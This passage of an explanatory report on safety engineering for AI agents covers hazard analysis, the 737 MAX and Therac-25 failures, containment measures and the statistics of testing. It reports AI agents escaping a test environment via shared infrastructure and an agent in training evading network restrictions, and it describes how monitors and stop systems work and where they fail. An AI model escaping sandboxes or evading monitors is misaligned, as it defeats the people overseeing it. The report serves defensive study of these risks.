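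**An action can be stopped too soon or continued too long.** This is easiest to see in continuous actions, such as braking, but it also applies to a series of messages. The agent might send a recall notice to 300 of 500 customers, reach the mail server's hourly limit and report that it has finished. It might also keep reminding a client to sign a contract they signed yesterday. The team therefore requires the agent to check before each message whether the reason for it still holds, and to list any recipients it did not reach.

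The team could have thought of some of these cases without STPA. Going through all four forms helps because people who worry about leaks are likely to overlook the notice that never went out. The method still depends on a good drawing of the system. If the team leaves out the colleague who can edit the file, it may never find the problem with the approved offer.

### The assumption register

Each constraint depends on assumptions. Showing users the contents of an attachment prevents leaks only if they look. The team could record its assumptions like this:

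| Assumption | Owner | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Users look at attachments before approving them | Head of product design | Users approve more than 5 per cent of the wrong files planted in a monthly exercise |
| The address book marks outsiders correctly | The customer's mail administrator | A message marked as internal leaves the company's mail server |
| Stored permissions keep their purpose and expiry date | Engineer in charge of memory | A weekly check finds a permission without either |
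| The agent sends about 200,000 outside messages a day | Head of operations | The daily count passes 250,000 |

The sign has to be something the owner can observe before harm occurs, or soon enough to limit it. "Customers report leaks" would be a poor sign for the first row, because many customers will never find out. In practice, the owner should be a named person with the authority to reopen the analysis.

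Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register of risks record the scope of the analysis, its assumptions and methods, and each later change. Jackson and colleagues would also record the evidence for each assumption and the team's confidence in it. Participants in their workshop generally agreed that new evidence should trigger an update, not just the calendar. Such evidence could be a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption. The office agent gets a new model every month, so scheduled updates will partly coincide with those prompted by new evidence, but a failed assumption should prompt an update without waiting for the next release.

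### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when engineers change a system but keep the assumptions behind its hazard analysis. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, explain in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that MCAS made the MAX so similar to its predecessor that pilots needed no simulator training to switch.

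Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in late 2012, using pilots in a simulator. At that time, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated an unwanted activation "Major", meaning a significant loss of safety margin or increase in the crew's workload. In March 2016 Boeing left the high-speed limit almost unchanged but raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times as much, without changing the rating.

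KNKT reports that Boeing kept the overall rating because the high-speed cases, which it considered worse than the low-speed case, had barely changed. Boeing had rated the low-speed case "Minor" in the simulator. But KNKT found that no simulator test had let MCAS move the stabiliser by the full 2.5 degrees, which is hard to reconcile with Boeing's account.

Only the two higher ratings, "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic", required an FMEA and a fault tree, so Boeing did neither for an unwanted activation of MCAS. MCAS took its reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from a single sensor. KNKT concluded that an FMEA could have identified this kind of single point of failure.

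Boeing's engineers also simulated a fault by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have done, but they never fed MCAS a false sensor reading. A false reading would also have set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The test pilots therefore faced only one of the several problems that a faulty sensor would cause at once. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed that pilots would correct the stabiliser each time. Following guidance from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing assumed that crews would respond within three seconds.

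On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali replaced an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX. On the next flight, the new sensor gave readings about 21 degrees higher than the one on the other side. The crew landed safely, but the captain's report left out the stall warning and the difficulty of controlling the aircraft. The next morning, the same aircraft crashed after taking off from Jakarta as Flight 610.

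When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the control column in under two seconds. That met the three-second assumption if it counted as a response, but it did not stop MCAS. The stabiliser kept moving for ten seconds before he used the electric trim switches to move it back. The second time, he used them after eight seconds. He kept control for a while by repeatedly trimming the nose up, then handed over to the first officer without explaining that he had been doing so. The first officer did not trim enough, and the aircraft kept descending. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound limit in certification rules for brief two-handed use. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

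The pilots knew nothing about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals and training. The aircraft should also have displayed a message when its two sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled this message on aircraft without an optional indicator. Boeing discovered the error after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the fix for a later update. KNKT also criticised Lion Air's maintenance, its reporting of defects and the crew's coordination.

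A second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, as Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

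The case supports using both kinds of method. The faulty sensor was a broken part, and an ordinary FMEA could have exposed Boeing's reliance on it. The pilots' situation is closer to the problems STPA is designed to find, since they were controllers whose process model did not include MCAS. A register could have linked the three-second assumption to the original limit of 0.6 degrees, so that engineers went back to the simulator when the limit was raised. The office agent's developer would face the same decision if it raised the agent's limit on outside messages per session from five to fifty, because users who read five messages carefully may not do the same with fifty.

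### Hazards that nobody has listed

Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify and limit the ways their systems fail, whereas frontier AI systems have open-ended abilities and operate in open-ended environments. No team can list most of what a general-purpose model might do, as Boeing's engineers could have done for MCAS, which had one task and one control surface to move. Published lists of risks help, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that they can look more complete than they are. Incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attracted attention, and they cannot include harms that have not happened yet.

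This affects how far a developer can trust a risk estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combine scenarios with estimates of their probability and harm. In simplified form, the expected harm per year is

R = f₁p₁h₁ + f₂p₂h₂ + … + fₙpₙhₙ

where f is how often a scenario starts in a year, p the chance that it runs to completion and h the harm if it does. Every scenario the team leaves out would have added something to R. Even if all the estimates are accurate, the result is therefore only a minimum. Participants in the workshop said that many current methods may produce lower bounds of this kind. A lower bound can still help a developer decide which leak to fix first, but it cannot show that the total risk is acceptable.

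One response is to search for hazards without starting from familiar scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and permissions let it do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system, and consider what could happen if the system does something well as well as if it does it badly. For the office agent, they might consider its fluent writing together with its access to personnel files, and find that a user could have it write cruel messages to a colleague using details from those files. They would probably miss this hazard if they considered only the system's mistakes.

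Workshop participants also expected the field to need several risk models. If models with different structures rank the same safeguard highest, a developer has more reason to choose it, even if their estimates of total harm differ widely. If the rankings differ, the team can look for the assumption that causes the disagreement. Many participants doubted that more detailed models would help while data are scarce, because extra detail can make a guess look precise. Experiments can check individual steps in a risk model, such as how much an AI system helps novices with a hacking task, without waiting for a catastrophe to test the whole model.

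Even after all this, the list of what could go wrong will be incomplete. Touzet and colleagues therefore argue for combining estimates of probability with firm guarantees against events that would be unacceptable at any probability. For example, the office agent's developer can have the mail server refuse to send any one session's messages to more than 20 outside addresses. The limit would apply even if the agent tried to send a confidential file to thousands of strangers for a reason the developer had not foreseen.

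## Designing limits and a way back

Developers can build in several measures that let people contain or undo an unexpected mistake, such as the mail server's limit of 20 outside addresses per session. All of these measures require money or time or remove some functions, and any of them can fail.

### Restricting what the agent can do

Under the rule of least permission, a program gets only the access that its current task requires. Yue's agent had more access than it needed, since it only had to suggest what to delete. The office agent's developer could let each session read files and mail, but grant permission to send or delete for one task at a time. Users would face more interruptions, and administrators would have many small permissions to manage. Access can also widen gradually, as people grant more of it to fix urgent problems and nobody withdraws it. Putting an expiry date on each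 permission prevents this, although some permissions will then expire in the middle of a legitimate task.

Limits on rate and spending reduce the damage a fault can do before someone notices it. The 20-address limit would block a recall notice to 500 customers, so an administrator must be able to raise it for a single job. It also does little against a fault that affects every session, because a million sessions could still reach 20 million addresses a day. The developer also needs a limit on the total, perhaps 250,000 outside messages a day, the level that already triggers a review under the assumption register. A spending limit might end any session that has used £5 of computing. This would stop an agent from retrying an impossible task all night, but it would also cut off some long tasks that were nearly finished.

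Separation means running the agent where it can reach outside systems only through a few checked routes. An office agent whose only route is the mail server cannot look up a supplier's website. If customers want that function, engineers have to build a new route for it. Separation fails when the agent's environment and the outside systems share something the agent can exploit. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment by exploiting weaknesses in shared research infrastructure, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

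A developer can also freeze learning, so that the agent is the same in week four as when the developer tested it. Users would then have to repeat their preferences every session. A compromise is to let the memory store preferences but not permissions, and to delete entries after 90 days. This can fail if the agent can store what it learns elsewhere. For example, an agent that can edit files could leave notes in a shared document and read them the next day. The limit therefore has to cover every place the agent can both write to and read from.

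### Saved versions and the decision to stop

To restore the March version of an agent, the developer needs the memory, tools and written procedures that went with it, as well as the saved model. The March model also has to be able to read any memories that April's version has written since. The developer can be sure that all this works only by trying it. Each month, it could return 1 per cent of users to the previous version, time the process and check that their work still opens. This test uses some storage and computing, and those users briefly lose a month of improvements. The older version may also have a security hole that the newer one closed.

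Rollback fails if the fault is older than the oldest copy. If the office agent shortened Anna's permission in June but didn't send her the wrong prices until September, a week of daily copies would be useless. Monthly copies going back a year would include the original permission. But customers may not want a supplier to keep their data that long, and restoring an old copy would erase everything useful the agent had learned since. A log of each change to the memory would let the developer undo only the harmful one.

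The last measure is for the system to stop by default when a warning is unresolved. Stopping can also do harm, for example if a notice has to reach a supplier by 30 June, so somebody has to define a safe way to stop. For the office agent, a safe stop might mean keeping all drafts, sending nothing and telling the user about any deadline. Stopping by default fails if the person who wants the work finished can dismiss the warning with one keystroke.

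### The Therac-25

Operators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had such a key. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, regulators' files and letters, but could learn little about how AECL had developed the software.

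The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-rays required a beam current about 100 times that used for electrons, and a turntable had to move the right equipment into the beam's path to make either treatment safe. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against a wrong set-up. AECL did not duplicate all of these devices in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. A single programmer had developed that software from the code for the even older Therac-6, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20. The company's 1983 safety analysis, a fault tree, left out programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification.

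A normal single dose was around 200 rads.

| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Said that the suspected fault was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | Blamed a switch, but could not reproduce the failure |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown | Wrote that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the injury |
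| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Said that an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Up to 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Found a software error after the hospital's physicist showed how to trigger it |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Found a different software error |

Three of the patients died from the overdose or its complications. The woman in Marietta lost a breast and the use of her arm.

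In Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", for "proceed", each time it stopped, until the fifth stop required a full reset. This was standard practice, because operators saw such malfunctions often and had come to see them as harmless. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Canada's radiation regulator told AECL to make such malfunctions end the treatment, but AECL only reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. AECL also did not install an independent check on the turntable's position, which a consultant had recommended.

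AECL modified the switch and claimed that the change made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Partly because of that claim, staff in Yakima did not suspect an overdose when a patient developed striped burns three months later. They X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told them that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton.

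The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients with its machine before its first accident, and the operator had become very fast at the keyboard. She typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron and started the treatment. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during most of that time the software did not register corrections. Leveson and Turner explain that the turntable could therefore move to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed dose, because the beam had overwhelmed its sensors. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear the patient. She pressed "P" to continue, and he received a second burst as he was getting up to find help.

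Three weeks later the same thing happened to another man. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The software had not changed since the first 500 patients, but the operator had become quicker with practice, so she was using the machine in a way its tests had not covered.

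The Therac-20 had the same error. At the University of Chicago, a physicist had noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever new students used the machine, sometimes three times a week. He found that the students' unusual edits triggered the error, but the protective circuits kept the beam off. The same code was lethal when reused in the Therac-25. The circuits had also hidden the error, because nobody had investigated the fault while it was causing no injuries. A developer should therefore treat each activation of a safeguard as a possible sign of a fault elsewhere.

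After the second Yakima accident, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25. The final repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam after one excessive pulse, whatever the software did. An AECL manager acknowledged that the changes the company had planned after the Tyler accidents but not yet installed would have prevented the last overdose. Leveson and Turner conclude that correcting software errors one at a time did not make the machine safe, because "there will always be another bug". The strongest argument for independent hardware is that it worked on the Therac-20 before anyone knew about the software error.

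### When safeguards fail together

Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have got its factor of 100,000 by multiplying the small probability of a switch failure by those of other safeguards failing. That calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the office agent has three safeguards against sending a wrong file, and each misses 10 per cent of cases. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

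0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that in one case in twenty, a single circumstance defeats all three safeguards. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, so in the remaining 95 per cent of cases it misses about 5.3 per cent. The share that gets through is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5 per cent

In the earlier fault tree, the agent attached the wrong file to 20 outside messages a day. One of these would leak every 50 days if the safeguards were independent, but every day with the shared weakness. Each safeguard performs the same in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

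A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave the leaks at 5 per cent, while one that missed half of all cases for unrelated reasons would reduce them to 2.5 per cent. A crude safeguard that works differently can therefore help more than another good one of the same kind.

To find shared causes, the developer can list what each safeguard depends on:

| Safeguard | What it uses to judge a file | Who maintains it |
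|---|---|---|
| User's approval | The file's name and a preview | Product design team |
| Monitor built from the agent's own model | The file's name and the agent's summary | Model team |
| Mail server's block on confidential files | A label set when someone saves the file | Customer's mail administrator |

If someone saves the salary list as "latest budget" without a label, the mail server will not block it, and the name will mislead both the monitor and any user who skips the preview. The developer could instead have the server search attachments for salary data, a check that would not depend on the file's name or label.

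Because the monitor comes from the same training as the agent, it may accept the agent's mistakes. The developer can test this by giving it wrong files chosen by people and wrong files chosen by the agent. If it misses 10 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, the monitor and the agent probably share a blind spot. A different model might be a better monitor, even if it is less capable. Updating the monitor and the agent in different weeks would also keep one bad update from affecting both at once.

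Another test is to plant 100 wrong files and record what each safeguard would have done, without letting any of them intervene. If the failures are independent, probably no file will get past all three. With the shared weakness, about five will, provided that the planted files resemble real mistakes. Engineers should also check hardware backups for shared causes. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective published 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the backups that remain.

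### OpenAI's changes of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced stricter limits on its research, citing the Hugging Face incident and the possible "Critical" capability of Astra. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

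OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It designed its network controls so that a breach of one program or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody needs them. Many Astra jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to the new environments.

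Monitoring starts with small classifiers that examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that are more expensive to run, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". Unlike the Therac-25's "P" key, this rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But people still have to act on it, and an hour could pass between the first suspicion and the pause, during which the office agent would run about 42,000 sessions.

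The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used to run the models it covers (inference compute). If it covered half of OpenAI's inference compute, it would add 10 per cent to the total. OpenAI did not disclose the share it covers but said it would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

On 20 September, an agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run was still going more than two hours after the review began. OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening. It also found similar cases whose seriousness the monitor had underrated, and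 added blocks at two independent levels, each meant to be enough on its own.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company introduced in November to stop research jobs. A model can produce output for a job only while the system authorises it, so a stop does not depend on the job's own code, which researchers often change. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that output ends within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that the system blocks all requests if it fails. An outage could therefore halt safe research. The 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to stop the job, and in September that decision seems to have taken most of the time.

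Outsiders could verify little of this. CIOL points out that by mid-November OpenAI had published no independent test results for Control Room and no figures on how often it stopped jobs or acted on false alerts. The company also replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors and reported that they would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that this was the company's own reconstruction, without published independent validation. Replaying a known incident is an easy test because the developers already know what the monitors need to catch.

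According to Diario TI, OpenAI is still assessing whether its classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends a random 5 per cent of the activity they do not flag to the next layer of monitoring. This practice would suit other developers too, because it lets a developer find out what its classifiers miss.

### Warnings that people click through

Critics can argue that a heavily restricted agent is useless, and that constant warnings teach people to ignore them. The Therac-25 supports the second point. The office agent has the same problem, because users must approve 200,000 outside messages a day and only 20 carry a wrong file. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of the wrong files and flags 1 per cent of the other messages. It will raise about 2,000 false warnings a day and 18 real ones, so a user who dismisses every warning will be right more than 99 per cent of the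 time.

Fewer warnings may prevent more leaks. Suppose the monitor interrupts users only when a file is going to someone who has never received anything from that folder. If 5,000 messages a day meet that condition, and 15 of the wrong files are among them, the monitor will raise about 50 false warnings and 13 or 14 real ones. If users act on nine in ten of the real warnings, they will stop about 12 leaks. The broader monitor would do better only if users acted on more than two-thirds of its warnings, and the monthly exercise with planted files would show whether they did.

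It also matters who can dismiss a warning. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that pauses a long-running session and prompts the user to look more closely. The user may continue if the alarm was false. This keeps the agent useful, but the user making that decision is also waiting for the result, as the operator in Tyler was. The August rule also brings in the safety and security teams, who have less reason to hurry. No company could have these teams review 2,000 warnings a day, but they could review the few that involve serious or irreversible harm.

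The complaint about usefulness applies less to limits that require nothing from the user. Few users would notice a limit of 20 outside addresses, and the Therac-20's circuits caused the clinic the minor inconvenience of some blown fuses. But separation and narrow permissions remove functions that people want, and if the office agent becomes too awkward, employees may connect their mail to a less restricted product. A developer can reduce that risk by delaying actions instead of forbidding them. If the agent holds each outside message for ten minutes before sending it, users can cancel a mistake without having to approve every message.

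## Working out how much testing is enough

Suppose the office agent's developer runs the April update through 3,000 test sessions and sees no failures. After release, the agent will run another 3,000 sessions in less than five minutes. The developer needs to know how often the update could fail in use and still pass a test of that size.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a session fails. If p is the same for every session and one session's result does not affect another's, the chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians often reject a value of p if it would produce such a good result less than 5 per cent of the time. The borderline value satisfies

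(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, 3,000 test sessions without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. An agent that runs a million sessions a day could therefore still fail about 1,000 times a day.

| Clean test sessions | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
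|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

The second row applies to the rule the developer wrote in March, which required 10,000 sessions without an unauthorised deletion. A model that would delete files in 300 sessions a day has about a 5 per cent chance of passing that test.

This result is usually called "95 per cent confidence", which is easy to misread. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, it means that a system with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. It does not mean that this system has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. To work that out, the developer would also need to know how likely it was, before the test, that the system was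 good enough.

If one of the 3,000 sessions fails and the team blames bad luck and keeps testing, it needs about 4,740 sessions in all to claim an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, because the bound with one failure in n sessions is about 4.7/n. But a model whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 can now pass with either no failures in 3,000 sessions or one in 4,740, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent. The team should therefore decide on the number of sessions, and on any second attempt, before it starts.

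The same calculation shows why test driving cannot establish whether driverless cars are safe. In 2013 American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would have taken existing fleets tens or even hundreds of years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many of them are on the road, which is an example of the Collingridge dilemma.

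### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system that has never failed is likely to go on without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that the observer has no idea beforehand what λ is. If the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, high rates become less believable, in proportion to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all the rates gives

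P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run without failure has an even chance of doing so for the same length of time again. Its chance of lasting ten times as long is one in 11. If the office agent passes 3,000 sessions, its chance of a first day without a failure is 3,000 in 1,003,000, or about 0.3 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini considered aircraft software, for which the target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer with no other knowledge would have to watch the software run for a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years on a single machine, to have even odds that it would run for another billion without failure.

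Developers more often find a failure, fix the fault that caused it and test again. Reliability growth models use the times between failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After the 40th failure, its total testing time was 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure; after the 130th, the ratio was 70. Each improvement took proportionally more testing because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing one improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

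A fix can also introduce a new fault, although most growth models assume that fixes work or that the bad ones average out. This assumption is especially weak for the office agent because retraining changes the whole model at once. A fault that the team removed in April may therefore return in May.

Cheap computing has since made much larger tests possible. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation can now supply very long test runs, but point out that this makes other doubts more important, such as whether the simulator and the program that marks the results are trustworthy. The office agent's developer could run three million simulated sessions overnight. But if the marking program misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result is twice what the rule of three gives. Littlewood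 and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, though others often credit them with one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing the developer can afford.

### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the test results. But the standard method requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, so analysts often choose a probability distribution for convenience. When tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that choice.

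Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the engineers state how confident they are (θ) that the failure rate is no higher than a design target ε. The method then searches all the detailed beliefs consistent with that statement for the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is below a required limit p is at least

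θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good system barely meets its target and a bad one barely exceeds the limit. A much worse system would probably have failed during the test.

The table shows how many clean trials are needed for 95 per cent confidence, assuming a design target 100 times better than the required limit. The mileages come from Zhao and colleagues, and the last column applies their formula to the office agent with a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 sessions.

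| Belief before testing | Miles for a car to match human drivers | Sessions for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| None stated (rule of three) | 275 million | 3,000 |
| 90 per cent sure of meeting the target | 69 million | 755 |
| 10 per cent sure of meeting the target | 476 million | 5,200 |

A team that wants to test less therefore has to justify its 90 per cent. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify separately, and on how often similar systems with similar checks proved sound. The office agent's limit of 20 outside addresses is simple enough for this approach, but it is hard to see what would justify 90 per cent for the language model itself. The method also requires much more testing once failures occur. To claim a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, a fleet would need about 79 billion miles,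 compared with about 5 billion by the classical calculation.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's driving. The monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. They found that if the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind, even an estimate intended to be conservative can be dangerously optimistic. The office agent's log should likewise distinguish an unnecessary question to the user from a confidential file sent to a stranger.

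### What changes when the system adapts

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble what will happen after release. With an adaptive system, that can fail in several ways.

Once the agent has a memory, sessions with the same customer are no longer independent. Suppose the 3,000 test sessions came from 60 customers, 50 from each, and the dangerous fault is a badly shortened permission in a customer's memory. Either all 50 of a customer's sessions are exposed to the fault or none are. The developer has therefore tested only 60 memories, so the upper bound is 3 in 60, or 5 per cent of customers.

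The way people use a system also changes. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that engineers had no way to use a figure from one environment to work out the figure for another. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test sessions involved a bulk mailing and none failed. For bulk mailings, the test then rules out only failure rates above 1 in 10. This matters little while such mailings make up 1 per cent of use. But if users find that the April version is good at them and the share rises to 20 per cent, the test can no longer rule out 20,000 failures a day from bulk mailings alone.

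The third problem is that evidence about one version of a system supports claims about the next only if there is an argument that the next is no worse, and the amount of new testing needed depends heavily on how strong that argument is. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car whose old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to claim human-level safety given the strong belief in the table. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million. If they are 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because their strong belief about meeting the target applied only to the old version.

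A longer record for the old version may not help much. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle has passed 200 scenarios in a new setting. Confidence in its safety is 84.4 per cent without any evidence from the old setting. Adding 1,000 passes from the old setting raises this to about 89.9 per cent, where it levels off. Doubts also accumulate over updates. If the office agent's developer is 99 per cent sure each month that the latest update has not made the agent worse, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 89 per cent sure that none of the year's twelve updates did.

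### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer can learn more from the same number of test requests by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a way to do this. A language model's replies vary, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. The researchers estimate the chance q that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour, either from the model's own probabilities for particular words or by sampling many replies.

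They then convert each q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises. According to the statistical theory of extreme values, the highest scores in a large sample often follow a simple pattern. If a fraction 1/n of requests score above s, then

ln(1/n) ≈ a × s + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n. Suppose the office agent's developer measures the chance that a request leads to a wrong attachment and gets the first two rows below. A line through those two points gives the other three rows.

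| Requests | Chance of failure that they exceed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 0.01 per cent | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | Measured |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 0.6 per cent | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 2 per cent | Forecast |
| Worst 1 in 1 million | 5 per cent | Forecast |

The worst request on a typical day would therefore fail about one time in 20, even if the developer saw no wrong attachments in the test.

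Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with what happened in up to 90,000 others. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been much larger. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

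The researchers also tested whether particular standing instructions would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in these tests was only 5 percentage points, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions and might behave differently in open-ended work.

The method has two important limits. A forecast is based on ten requests, so an unlucky sample can change it a lot. Jones and colleagues also did not study what happens when requests after release differ from those in the test. They suggest building the test from past usage, but attackers adapt their requests and ordinary users find new things to ask for.

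### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes a method the company developed, called Deployment Simulation. Staff take recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information and delete the model's last reply. The candidate model then writes a new one. Automated graders count each known kind of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. After release, the company runs the same graders on real traffic to check how well the simulation predicted misbehaviour.

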